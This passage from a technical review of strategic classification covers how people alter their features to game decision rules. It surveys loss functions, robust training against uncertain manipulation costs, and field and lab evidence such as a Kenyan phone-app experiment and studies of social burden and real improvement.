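| Original score minus bar | Hinge at manipulated input, qualified / unqualified | Strategic hinge, qualified / unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 2.9 |
| −1.9 | 1 / 1 | 0.9 / 1.1 |
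| −2.1 | 3.1 / 0 | 1.1 / 0.9 |

An agent whose score drops from −1.9 to −2.1 can no longer reach the acceptance threshold. The naive loss jumps at that point, while the strategic hinge loss changes by 0.2. The naive loss is also the same for an unqualified agent who gets in easily and one who barely does.

The strategic hinge needs no inner optimisation and is never lower than the strategic loss. It isn't convex in w and b, because the term α‖w‖ lowers the loss of qualified agents. With one known cost, the learner can easily avoid this non-convexity by substituting b′ for b − α‖w‖, which gives the ordinary hinge loss with bar b′. A learner who can choose the bar freely can therefore train an ordinary support vector machine and raise its bar by α‖w‖. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld warn that training on a surrogate and then shifting the bar needn't give a good strategic classifier. By their own result,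 though, the shifted classifier makes exactly as many mistakes after gaming as the original makes without it. The strategic hinge is more useful when the learner can't shift the bar freely or doesn't know how far to shift it.

### Finding the best response to a neural network

The shortest way across a straight boundary has a simple formula, but a neural network's boundary can bend anywhere. Perdomo and colleagues dealt with this by letting agents maximise the network's raw score minus the cost. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025) show in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* that with a linear score and squared-distance cost, every such agent moves the same distance in the same direction, wherever she starts. Some therefore go farther than they need to, and others stop before reaching a boundary they could have crossed.

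Geary and colleagues go back to what agents want, which is the lowest-cost input that gets them in. Write s(z) for the network's score at input z, with acceptance above 0 and worth 2. The agent at x then solves

minimise c(x, z), subject to s(z) ≥ ε and c(x, z) < 2

where ε is a tiny positive number. To handle the two conditions, the method adds a penalty for breaking each one:

c(x, z) − λ( s(z) − ε ) + μ( c(x, z) − 2 )

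The algorithm alternates between adjusting z to lower this expression and raising the penalty rates λ and μ while z violates the conditions. At the end, it checks that moving to z gets the agent accepted at a cost below 2. If not, the agent stays at x.

On linear classifiers, the method reproduced the exact best response in a two-dimensional test. On networks, it may find only a local optimum. The method is guaranteed to be exact only if the accepted region is convex. Geary and colleagues say that a convex score and a convex cost are enough, but a convex score can surround the agent with an oval of rejected inputs that has more than one locally shortest way out.

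The final check ensures that any gaming the method finds is real, but the method can miss some. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, the June 2026 sequel, therefore compares response methods by how many agents they get accepted. Against ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, the new method found more gaming than the raw-score method on eight of nine datasets. On Give Me Some Credit, a set of loan records, it got 21% of people accepted, compared with 5% for the raw-score method. Missed gaming can bias measured accuracy in either direction, because missing gaming by unqualified agents makes a classifier look more accurate, while missing it by qualified agents makes the classifier look less accurate.

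In results from 2025 on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, a network with standard training correctly classified 73.6% of people when nobody changed their data in response to it, and 50.0% when they did, which is no better than chance. Retraining the network against the new responses raised accuracy on the changed data to 54.3% but lowered accuracy on unchanged data to 62.5%.

The 2026 paper also accounts for how agents' responses change with the network. An agent's optimal input satisfies a set of equations involving the penalty rates and the network's weights. If the weights change slightly, the input must change so that the equations still hold. The implicit function theorem gives that change, which supplies the missing part of the slope. Computing it exactly requires inverting a matrix for each agent, so the method approximates it with the first few terms of a series.

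This takes a lot of computation because the standard setting runs 1,000 steps of the response calculation for every batch of training data. The version with the full slope has to cap that number to keep the computation manageable. The networks are small, however, and a single graphics card from 2018 was enough.

The table gives percentage accuracy after simulated gaming. For each dataset, the researchers set the cost so that about half of the people could game a linear classifier trained in the standard way.

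| Dataset | Standard ERM | Retraining, raw-score response | Retraining, new response | Full slope, new response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer churn | 80.8 | 67.6 | 81.3 | 85.5 |
| Credit card default | 81.6 | 81.3 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| Employee | 74.9 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 76.9 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.2 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 64.2 |
| Houses | 93.3 | 93.2 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| HR analytics | 78.8 | 80.3 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
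| Mobile c36 | 62.2 | 63.6 | 86.0 | 64.5 |
| Statlog | 71.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
| Water quality | 60.1 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 62.3 |

The full slope gives the best result on six datasets and ties with standard ERM on a seventh. But its typical gain over standard ERM is only about two percentage points, and on several datasets the gain is within the margin of error. On the mobile data, the full slope does much worse than retraining.

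Agents who move to get in also pose a theoretical puzzle, because they always stop where the score is ε. If the weights change slightly, such an agent moves to a slightly different input with the same score, so the loss on her doesn't change. When the slope is computed exactly, its two parts cancel for everyone who games the classifier, and the learner gets a signal only from people who stay put. The naive hinge loss has the same problem. Any signal the method gets from people who move must come from its approximations. The softened agents of 2021 avoid the problem because they don't all stop at the same score.

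### Training on one wrong cost

So far the learner has known what each change costs. If she doesn't, but can deploy several classifiers, she can learn about the costs from the responses, much as earlier sections described for unknown graphs. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld study the case where she gets only one attempt, as with a financial regulation or a vaccination campaign during an epidemic. She has labeled original inputs but must guess the cost.

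Suppose half the applicants are qualified and have a score of 0.4, and the rest are unqualified and have a score of −0.4. The learner believes that people can raise their score by up to 1. Any threshold above 0.6 and up to 1.4 would then classify everyone correctly, and she picks the middle one, 1.0. But people can actually raise their score by up to 1.5, so everyone gets in, including the unqualified half. A threshold of 1.25 would have classified everyone correctly in both cases.

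Now move the two groups to 0.1 and −0.1. The perfect thresholds lie between 0.9 and 1.1 with a reach of 1, and between 1.4 and 1.6 with a reach of 1.5, so no threshold is perfect for both. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that for any two costs that weigh changes differently, however slightly, some population has a perfect linear classifier under each cost, but a classifier that is perfect under one misjudges an entire class under the other. The proof places the two classes closer together than the difference in reach. So a learner who trains on a single guess of the cost has no useful guarantee without knowing something about the population.

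That is a worst case, and the damage is smaller on ordinary data. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also calculate it for two equally common classes with bell-shaped distributions. If the centres are four standard deviations apart, the best classifier classifies 97.7% of people correctly. By their formula, misjudging the reach by a fifth of a standard deviation lowers this by only 0.2 percentage points, but an error of one standard deviation lowers it by 5.7 points and an error of two by 22.7.

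When changes cost little, a small error in the estimated cost causes a large error in the estimated reach. If acceptance is worth 1 and a unit of change costs 0.02, people can move up to 50 units, but a learner who estimates the cost at 0.03 expects them to move at most about 33. Deliberately overestimating the reach doesn't solve the problem, as the section on manipulation graphs showed.

### Preparing for a family of costs

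Instead of one guess, the learner can specify a family C of plausible costs, for example a range for each feature, and choose the classifier whose worst result over the family is best:

minimise over h the maximum over c in C of the strategic loss of h under c

In the first example, with reaches from 1 to 1.5, this objective gives a threshold between 1.1 and 1.4, which makes no mistakes. In the second, the lowest worst-case error is 50%, which the learner could also get by rejecting everyone. Preparing for a family of costs uses any gap between the classes but can't help without one.

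Levanon and Rosenfeld tried this objective in 2021 on two well-separated clouds of points. The learner assumed a reach of 1, but the true reach was 2. Training on the wrong cost gave 74% accuracy, training on a family of costs that included the true one gave 91%, and training on the true cost gave nearly 100%. They had no proof that their method would find the best classifier.

To get one, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld extend the strategic hinge loss to other costs:

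max( 0, 1 − y·(w·x − b + u·D_c(w)) )

Here u is the greatest distance worth moving, measured in units of the cost c, and D_c(w), called the dual norm, is the most that one unit can add to the score. D_c(w) is large when the classifier puts weight on features that are easy to change. For straight-line distance, D_c(w) is the length of w, which gives the 2022 version.

Shifting the bar no longer makes this loss convex, because each cost in the family needs a different shift. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld instead add a penalty of λ·u·D_c(w) for each cost c, inside the maximum. The loss is then convex for every cost if λ is at least the share of qualified people. The usual penalty on the length of w would have to be much larger, because it must allow for the feature that is easiest to change.

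When λ equals the share of qualified people, the penalty exactly cancels the credit that the strategic hinge gives them for being able to move. Training then treats qualified people roughly as if they had to stay put, while unqualified people can still move, much as in the loss of Lechner and Urner. In the example with scores of 0.4 and −0.4, the penalised loss is lowest when every weight is zero, so the learner treats everyone alike. Without the penalty, the same worst-case hinge loss can reach zero. With two equal groups like these, all-zero weights minimise the penalised loss whenever the reach exceeds the gap between the groups. A smaller λ would cancel less of this credit, but convexity would no longer be guaranteed.

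With the penalty in place, the algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Find the worst cost in the family for the current classifier. The cost affects the loss only through the single number D_c(w), and the sample loss is made up of straight pieces as this number varies. The computer sorts the training examples by the point at which each one's loss changes slope, and checks the loss at each of these points.
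2. Adjust the weights along the slope of the loss under that worst cost. Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, says that this is also a slope of the worst-case loss.

For n examples with d features, the first step takes order nd + n log n time. After T rounds, the penalised worst-case loss on the sample is within a constant times 1/√T of the lowest possible, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds. For straight-line distance, the constant doesn't grow with the number of features. Sampling error adds a term of order 1/√n, and the bound holds for all costs in the family at once.

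A second algorithm works with small batches of data. The worst cost on a small batch may not be the worst for the population, so the algorithm keeps a list of candidate costs and gradually shifts weight towards those that cause the most loss. The list can be short because only D_c(w) matters, so it is enough to move all the features' costs together from one end of their ranges to the other. A full grid of candidates would grow exponentially with the number of features. The rate is again 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors.

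Both algorithms are for linear classifiers, and Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld report no experiments. If the true cost lies outside the family of costs, the guarantee no longer holds. They conjecture, but do not show, that performance would then degrade gradually.

### Costs that depend on the learner's own rule

A learner's decisions can also change what manipulation costs. When American colleges made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand for test preparation fell, and so did its price, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, model a college that chooses rules for two successive years. It knows this year's costs. Next year's will come from a family that depends on this year's rule, and the college will see them before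 it chooses next year's rule. Its objective this year is to minimise

this year's loss + the maximum, over next year's possible costs, of the lowest loss achievable next year

In each year the loss is the strategic hinge of Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld.

An exhaustive search for the best rule took 4.9 hours on a small problem. Alhanouti and colleagues cut this to about 12 seconds by replacing the dual norm with a simpler upper bound and turning the rest into linear conditions. The resulting loss was on average 24.5% higher than the optimum.

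For their main experiment they generated 10,000 applicants, with test scores and numbers of extracurricular activities that match published American statistics. An applicant counts as qualified if a weighted sum, 85% test score and 15% activities, is high enough, with some random errors near the cutoff. In the first year, changing the number of activities costs more than changing the test score. The table compares a college that anticipates its effect on costs with one that ignores it, per 100 applicants in each year:

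| | Anticipates | Ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in year 1 | 26.8 | 25.9 |
| Mistakes in year 2 | 7.4 | 23.7 |
| Manipulations by unqualified applicants, both years | 15.7 | 41.1 |
| Manipulations by qualified applicants, both years | 23.7 | 11.0 |

The first college makes slightly more mistakes in year 1 but far fewer in year 2, because its rule is harder to game. The rule also leads more than twice as many qualified applicants to manipulate their features.

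How much of this would carry over to a real college depends on the assumed link between rules and costs, which Alhanouti and colleagues set by hand. In the experiment, the cost of manipulating a feature can fall further the next year if the feature is given more weight, but in their own example of optional tests, costs fell when colleges gave the tests less weight. The link also depends on the absolute size of the weights, even though halving all of them would leave every decision the same. Unless something fixes that size, a college in the model can raise the cost of manipulation just by publishing the same rule with smaller numbers.

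## How real people respond

Nearly all the accuracy figures so far come from simulations in which a computer calculates each agent's best response and changes her features accordingly. These simulations test how well a training method works when agents best-respond, but not whether people behave that way. The best-response assumption combines three claims, any of which can be false: people know the rule, they change their features whenever acceptance is worth more to them than the cost of the change, and they find the lowest-cost change that gets them accepted.

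### When some people stay where they are

Take the threshold example again, where people at 0.6 or above are qualified and the reach is 0.1. Now suppose that a share q of people, qualified or not, never respond to the rule. A threshold of 0.7 still keeps out everyone unqualified, but it rejects the qualified people between 0.6 and 0.7 who stay put. For any threshold t from 0.6 to 0.7, the error is

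q(t − 0.6) + (1 − q)(0.7 − t)

This is linear in t, so the best threshold is at one end of the range. If fewer than half of people stay put, the best threshold is 0.7, the same as for best-responding agents. If more than half stay put, it is 0.6, and a learner who trained for best responses does worse than one who ignored gaming. When q is close to one half, a small error in estimating it can switch the recommended threshold between 0.6 and 0.7.

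Retraining is even more fragile. When all agents best-responded, retraining raised the threshold from 0.60 to 0.65 and stopped there. If 1% of people don't change their scores, the data at 0.65 include a few rejected qualified people with scores between 0.60 and 0.65. On those data, lowering the threshold to 0.60 would admit them without admitting anyone unqualified, so the learner lowers it. Unqualified people then raise their scores to 0.60, and the threshold starts to rise again. No threshold is stable for any positive q.

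*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) proposes a "noisy response" model, which randomly shifts the point each agent aims for, so the population's overall response changes smoothly as the rule changes. For the same limit on the cost agents will bear, the optimal threshold is less strict than under exact best response. In simulations, the threshold became less strict as noise increased and approached the standard model's threshold as noise shrank to zero. The learner has to estimate the amount of noise and the cost of changes from data about individuals, which few studies have collected.

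### Paying people to game an app in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, report what they believe is the first field test of a rule designed to withstand gaming. They recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones in and around Nairobi and asked them to keep an app on their phones for about 16 weeks. The app recorded data such as when people called and texted, but not what they said. Many Kenyan lenders use similar apps to decide who gets a loan. Financial regulations kept the researchers from lending, so their app paid people according to characteristics, such as income, that it inferred from their phone use.

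The app offered each participant a "challenge" every week. In control weeks the payment didn't depend on behaviour, which gave the researchers people's original inputs. In other weeks the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. Participants saw the details only after agreeing to take part that week, so the offer couldn't influence who joined. The researchers also held focus groups to find the easiest ways to change each behaviour, and discussed these with participants, since people would probably discover them eventually.

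These payments reveal what changes cost. Björkegren and colleagues assume that changing a behaviour by an amount v costs

m·v² / 2g

where m depends on the behaviour and g is the person's gaming ability. Someone who earns w cents per action does best by adding g·w/m actions, so a known payment and an observed response together give the cost. An extra cent per action led people to send about 25 more texts a week, but to call only about 0.5 more people during working hours. People also differed. Those at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

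The rule in this experiment produces a score that sets the payment, instead of a decision to accept or reject. The standard rule fits weights to behaviour in the control weeks. The robust rule minimises the average of

( y − w₀ − w·(x + g·w/m) )²

where y is the payment a person should get, x is her original behaviour, and w/m divides each weight by the cost of that behaviour. This is strategic ERM with a squared loss. The constant w₀ absorbs any shift that is the same for everyone. Gaming therefore adds to the error only because some people do more of it than others.

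To keep the rules readable, the researchers allowed three behaviours in each. These are the rules for income, in US cents per action:

| Weekly behaviour | Standard rule | Robust rule | Cost m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | +0.625 | +0.542 | 0.591 |
| Outgoing texts | −0.395 | −0.107 | 0.035 |
| Incoming texts | +0.065 | not used | 0.038 |
| Texts from 6 pm to 10 pm | not used | −0.121 | 0.058 |

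The standard rule relies heavily on outgoing texts, which people can easily change. The robust rule cuts that weight by almost three-quarters.

In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people whose phone use resembled that of a high earner, an intelligent person or an active phone user. It randomly assigned each participant a target and a rule, and either kept the rule hidden or showed its weights and a calculator for working out the payment. The table gives the root mean squared error, which measures how far payments typically were from the correct amount. The average payment was about $3.

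| Target | Standard, hidden | Robust, hidden | Standard, disclosed | Robust, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $3.24 | $3.23 | $3.87 | $3.66 |
| Intelligence | $5.15 | $5.17 | $5.32 | $5.14 |
| Phone activity | $3.66 | $2.97 | $5.76 | $4.01 |
| All three | $4.00 | $3.80 | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Across all three targets, disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule's error was 13% lower than that of the disclosed standard rule, and only 8% higher than that of the hidden standard rule.

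These results favour the robust rule, but not by a statistically clear margin. The two disclosed rules differ by $0.62, and their standard errors are $0.51 and $0.41. Most of the gap comes from phone activity, where the robust rule was also better when hidden. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that its smaller weights may help even without disclosure. For income, the three behaviours explained less than 2% of the differences between people. Paying everyone the same amount, which nobody could have gamed, would therefore have had an error only about 1% higher in the control weeks.

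The experiment also allows a rough check of whether people best respond. Given the estimated costs, a person of ordinary gaming ability should have responded to the standard income rule by sending about 11 fewer texts and making one more call a week, which would have earned her about 5 cents. Participants who saw an income rule sent about 16 fewer texts and made 12 more calls than in control weeks. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but with standard errors of 15 texts and 9 calls, the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish a best response from no response.

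A simulation could not have produced any of these doubts, because the programmer decides how much people game. Björkegren and colleagues chose one simulation to show how standard methods can fail. In it, gaming raised the standard rule's squared error from 0.27 to almost 4,000, while the robust rule's error was 1.9. The effect of disclosure in Kenya was far smaller. The most solid finding is that the costs of manipulation can be measured and differ greatly between behaviours that look similar. Asking people to predict responses is cheaper than measuring them and may be good enough. When 177 people, including academics and online workers, predicted how Kenyans would respond to the payments, the costs implied by their predictions were too low on average but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs.

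### Guessing a hidden rule

Podimata notes that researchers have no standard model of people who know only part of the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, the source of the loan simulations described earlier, measures the effect of secrecy by the "price of opacity". This is the learner's error when people respond to their guess about the rule, minus her error when they respond to the rule itself.

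In the threshold example, the price can be positive or negative. Suppose everyone responds, but to a guess that is 0.05 too low or too high:

| What people believe | Error with a threshold of 0.60 | Error with a threshold of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| the true threshold | 10% | 0% |
| 0.05 too low | 0% | 10% |
| 0.05 too high | 5% | 5% |

A learner who ignored gaming and set a threshold of 0.60 benefits from wrong guesses, because some unqualified people move too little to pass and others don't try. The price of opacity is −10 or −5 percentage points, so she has a reason to hide her rule. A learner who trained for best responses and set a threshold of 0.70 needs qualified people to move up. The same mistakes make the price of opacity 10 or 5 points, so she has a reason to publish her rule.

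The loan simulations fit this pattern. The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues is built for applicants who know the rule, and it lost accuracy when applicants had to guess it. In Kenya, by contrast, secrecy helped the learner, since both rules had larger errors when disclosed. The Kenyan robust rule mainly reduces the weight on behaviours that are easy to change. It doesn't set a higher threshold that deserving people have to reach, so it loses little accuracy if nobody responds.

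Participants in Kenya guessed poorly at what the income rules rewarded. The rules favored more calls and fewer texts, but participants who knew only that they should act like high earners tended to do the opposite. These estimates are noisy, however.

### Gaming a welfare programme

In deployed systems, the stakes are higher but researchers have less control. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Colombia by Camacho and Conover (2011). After local officials learned the eligibility rule for social programmes, manipulation reached an amount equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover mention anecdotes of people hiding assets and families borrowing and lending children.

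A change in the records after disclosure can show that gaming took place and roughly how much it cost, but not who did it. A household might have hidden its assets or lied about them, or an official might have altered the form, and each has a different cost. The records also lack the original inputs of people who registered after disclosure, which the learner would need for strategic ERM. And they don't show the share of people who could have gamed the rule but chose not to, which is q in the threshold example.

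An experiment in Indonesia offers a hint about that share. Banerjee and colleagues (2018) found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, to seem poorer. If 16% is a share of owners, about five in six still told the truth, even though lying to an interviewer takes little effort. Some may not have realised that the question mattered, and others may have feared a check or disliked lying. A model in which everyone makes every worthwhile change would have predicted much more under-reporting.

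### Dividing ten hours

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) tested whether people can find a best response when they can see the rule. They asked 100 online participants to advise a relative on preparing a college application that an AI system would score. A bar chart showed the weight of each feature. Participants had 10 hours to divide between two features (a résumé and a cover letter) or among four (those two plus an interview and a LinkedIn profile). Each feature gained 5 points an hour for the first four hours spent on it, 2.5 for the next four and 1 after that.

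With two unequal weights, the best answer was 8 hours on the résumé and 2 on the cover letter. The fifth hour on the résumé added only 2.5 points, while the first hour on the cover letter added 5. Continuing with the résumé was right only because its weight was more than twice as large. The table shows how many participants got each version right:

| Version | Best answer | All hours on one feature | Other wrong answer |
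|---|---|---|---|
| 2 features, similar weights | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 features, similar weights | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 features, unequal weights | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| 4 features, unequal weights | 1 | 1 | 22 |

When weights were unequal, people spent too little time on the most important feature, by an average of 2.1 hours with two features and 4.1 hours with four, and too much on the least important one. In the hardest version, 18 of the 24 participants gave some time to the LinkedIn profile, which should have received none. When weights were similar, participants who made errors spent too much time on the résumé, which had started with a lower score.

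Large errors in how people divide their hours may still lower the score only slightly. If the weights were 0.75 and 0.25, for example, the best split would add 25 points to the total score, and a split of 6 hours and 4 hours would add 23.75. The study also provides little evidence about whether people would try to game a real rule, because participants earned an hourly wage and nobody's college place was at stake.

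Ebrahimi and colleagues model these errors as best responses to misread weights. They show that a learner can benefit when people are bad at gaming, but can also do worse than with rational agents, even if she knows about the bias. She can do worse because qualified people misread the weights too, and some of them fall short of a boundary they could have reached.

People may also ask a chatbot what to change. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) simulated this in five settings, including hiring, loans and law school admissions. In each, 1,000 simulated people followed advice from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 on how to divide their effort. The models received a description of the task but not the decision rule. On average, their advice raised scores about as much as the theoretical best response in most settings, and GPT-5's advice did better in two. It could do better because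 the study calculates the "best response" from a straight-line approximation to the rule, so it isn't always the true optimum.

The chatbots spread effort more evenly across features than the theory predicts, as did the participants in Ebrahimi and colleagues' study. But Xie and colleagues had no human participants, and left comparing the advice with what people do to future work.

### Replacing best response with prospect theory

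Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, replace the rational agent with one based on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. Their agent chooses the change that maximises

π(p)·(1 − r)^a − κ·π(1 − p)·r^b − κ·λ·c^b

Here p is her chance of acceptance after the change, c is the cost of the change, and λ sets how much cost matters. The other parts of the formula describe departures from rationality:

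- κ, set to 2.25 by default, makes losses and effort count more than gains.
- r is the agent's reference point, a rough estimate of how likely she is to get in, for example to the nearest fifth.
- π distorts probabilities. At one setting, it turns a 5% chance into about 13% and an 80% chance into about 60%.
- The exponents a and b, both below 1, make each additional unit of gain or loss count less than the one before.

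In the threshold example, loss aversion alone could cause qualified people to be rejected. Suppose cost is proportional to distance and people weigh it 2.25 times as heavily as the theory assumes. Their reach then falls from 0.1 to about 0.044. A threshold of 0.7 would wrongly reject the qualified people between 0.6 and about 0.656, an error of 5.6%, while a threshold of 0.644 would make almost no mistakes. Lv and colleagues call this excess strictness "over-defense".

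They also describe "under-defense", in which people change their features more than the theory predicts. Their example is a linear classifier whose agents go past the boundary, but those agents get the same decision as they would by stopping on it. Under-defense therefore harms a linear classifier only when unqualified people make a change that the theory says isn't worthwhile.

Most of the paper's tests use simulated agents. On six datasets, a classifier trained for prospect-theory agents was 9 to 13 percentage points more accurate against biased agents than one trained for rational agents. This advantage was again built into the simulation, because the researchers generated the biased agents from the same kind of model they used for training.

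The comparison on human data is more informative. Lv and colleagues use records of how people changed their features in a hiring task and a medical task. They attribute these records to the 2025 version of the study by Ebrahimi and colleagues. "Distance" is how far, on average, the change the model predicted was from the change a person made.

| Task | Accuracy, rational model | Accuracy, prospect theory | Distance, rational model | Distance, prospect theory |
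|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 68.4% | 79.8% | 0.297 | 0.148 |
| Medical treatment | 71.9% | 78.3% | 0.267 | 0.181 |

Prospect theory predicted people's changes better, and the classifiers trained with it were 11.4 and 6.4 points more accurate. It is uncertain how much of that gain would carry over to new people, because Lv and colleagues estimate the agents' parameters from the same human data and don't describe a separate test sample for these tasks. A model with several adjustable parameters will usually fit such data better than one without them, even if its psychological assumptions are wrong. Lv and colleagues also don't compare the prospect theory model with simpler alternatives, such as a rational agent with a shorter reach or a fixed share of people who never respond.

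## Qualified people who must pay, and people who really improve

Critics object to two features of the strategic loss. First, it counts a qualified person as correctly classified if she ends up accepted, no matter how much money or effort that took. Second, it takes her label from her original input, which assumes that nothing she does can make her more or less qualified.

### What qualified people pay

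In the threshold example, where people at 0.6 or above are qualified and the reach is 0.1, a threshold of 0.7 makes no mistakes. But a quarter of the qualified people, those between 0.6 and 0.7, must now change their features to get what a threshold of 0.6 would have given them for nothing. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this with the "social burden":

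social burden of h = the average, over qualified people, of the lowest cost of reaching an input that h accepts

The average includes people who would give up because the cost is too high. Milli and colleagues doubt that real people best-respond, so they want a measure that doesn't assume they do.

Let acceptance be worth 1, so that moving by 0.1 costs 1:

| Threshold | Strategic loss | Social burden |
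|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.65 | 5% | 0.031 |
| 0.70 | 0% | 0.125 |

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable when costs are what they call outcome-monotonic. Let L(x) be the share of people with features x who are qualified, and assume it is never zero. Costs are outcome-monotonic if the cost of a change depends only on L before and after, is zero when L falls, and grows with the size of a rise in L. Every classifier then has the same effect as a threshold on L, for the same reason as with separable costs. Raising the threshold never lowers anyone's cost of getting in. If raising it changes the accuracy, some people who used to get in no longer do, and some of them are qualified, so the burden rises. Any rule that is more accurate after manipulation than the best non-strategic rule therefore imposes a higher burden.

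The theorem needs its assumption about costs. Suppose admission to a college is worth 1, and the college can require either certificate A, which costs 0.5 to obtain, or certificate B, which costs 1.5.

| Certificates held | Qualified | Unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40 | 0 |
| only A | 1 | 0 |
| only B | 8 | 12 |
| neither | 1 | 38 |

On the original inputs, requiring A is the best rule, with 9 mistakes. Once the college publishes this rule, everyone without A buys it, and the college makes 50 mistakes with a social burden of 0.09. If it requires B, nobody buys anything, and it makes 14 mistakes with a burden of 0.06. Requiring B is both more accurate once applicants respond and less burdensome, because A, the more predictive certificate, is cheaper to buy. A learner may escape the trade-off between accuracy and burden if it can move weight onto features that are hard to game, but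 not if it can only raise its threshold.

### Who pays most

The burden can differ between groups. If two groups have the same features but every change costs one group κ times as much, the difference between their burdens is κ − 1 times the burden of the better-off group, so it grows whenever the learner raises the threshold. Suppose that changes cost one group twice as much in the threshold example. At a threshold of 0.7, its burden is 0.25 instead of 0.125, and its reach is only 0.05, so an eighth of its qualified members are rejected.

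Milli and colleagues prove a similar result for groups with equal costs, if qualified members of one group tend to look less qualified than those of the other. They illustrate it with 301,536 American credit scores, scaled from 0 to 100. Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Assuming that each extra point costs everyone the same, the gap in burden between the groups widened as the threshold rose, for every cost per point they tried. The difference in scores was observed in real borrowers, but the widening gap was calculated from that difference and the assumed costs, without any data on borrowers changing their scores in response to a threshold.

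### Replies open to the learner

A learner who accepts the objection can stop partway. In the threshold example, going from 0.60 to 0.65 removes half of the errors for a quarter of the burden. More generally, she can put the burden into the loss and minimise

strategic loss + μ · (total cost to qualified people, per head of population)

When μ is at least 1, the best threshold in the example is 0.6 + 0.1/μ. It is still 0.70 at μ = 1, which corresponds to Braverman and Garg's efficiency, and falls to 0.65 at μ = 2. Lechner and Urner's loss is cruder because it doesn't depend on how much each person pays.

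Milli and colleagues suggest several other ways to lower the burden:

- A university can drop an admission test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars and adds little accuracy.
- A learner can raise the threshold gradually, since people need time to find out how to game a rule. Self-published romance authors, for example, traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's recommendations.
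- She can settle for a Nash equilibrium instead of committing to the most accurate rule. In their model the equilibria form a range of thresholds with the most accurate one at the top, so every other equilibrium has a lower burden. In the threshold example, the range runs from 0.65 to 0.70.

All these responses give up some accuracy. Milli and colleagues also note that the burden may be more acceptable if the rule leads unqualified people to become qualified. The fixed-label objective rules out this kind of improvement.

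### When the change is real

A student who studies for an exam raises her score and may also become a better student. If y(x′) is the label a person has after moving to x′, the learner should look for

the h in H that minimises E[ ℓ( y( x̂(h) ), h( x̂(h) ) ) ]

Both the label and the prediction now come from the new input. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) studies this objective, assuming that a person who moves to x′ is as likely to be qualified as people who started there.

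For example, suppose an exam has scores from 1 to 5, a fifth of the applicants are at each score, and everyone can gain up to two points. The shares of qualified people at the five scores are 10%, 30%, 60%, 85% and 90%. The table gives the error of three rules:

| Accept from | Nobody responds | People game the exam | People really improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 45% | 29% |
| 4 | 25% | 29% | 13% |
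| 5 | 39% | 21% | 14% |

The best rule is different in each column. If people game the classifier, the learner has to keep out those at 2, and only a threshold of 5 does so. If people really improve, a threshold of 4 leads those at 2 and 3 to improve until they are 85% likely to be qualified, so accepting them is no longer a mistake.

With a single feature, the best threshold for real improvement is never below the threshold for people who don't respond, but it can be above the one for gaming, although Shrivastava and colleagues state that it always lies between the two. For example, if the shares were 10%, 30%, 55%, 60% and 95% and people could gain only one point, the best threshold would be 4 against gaming and 5 for real improvement, because the last point raises people's chances from 60% to 95%.

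Another of their results helps a learner who doesn't know how labels will change. Under their assumptions, the best rule against gaming never does worse than the best rule for people who don't respond. In the exam example, their error rates are 14% and 29%. Under the strict rule, the people at 1 and 2 stay where they are and are rejected, while the people at 3 and 4 climb to 5 and are accepted, and both decisions are usually right.

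The experiments support this less consistently. They used four real datasets and a synthetic one, with improvements simulated by a fitted model. Training for gaming gave a much lower error than standard training on income data (15.5% against 62.4%), but a much higher one on law school data (30.1% against 5.3%). The theorem is about the best possible rules, and a trained classifier may perform much worse than those. Training for real improvement gave the lowest error on four of the five datasets.

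### Telling gaming from improvement

Before choosing between the objectives, a learner needs to know which changes are real improvements. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish improvement from gaming in causal terms. A classifier encourages improvement if people's responses to it raise the average label, and otherwise it encourages gaming. In their example, a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may make people more skilled, or skilled people may contribute more. Both explanations fit the same records, but the company's rule produces better engineers only if the first is true.

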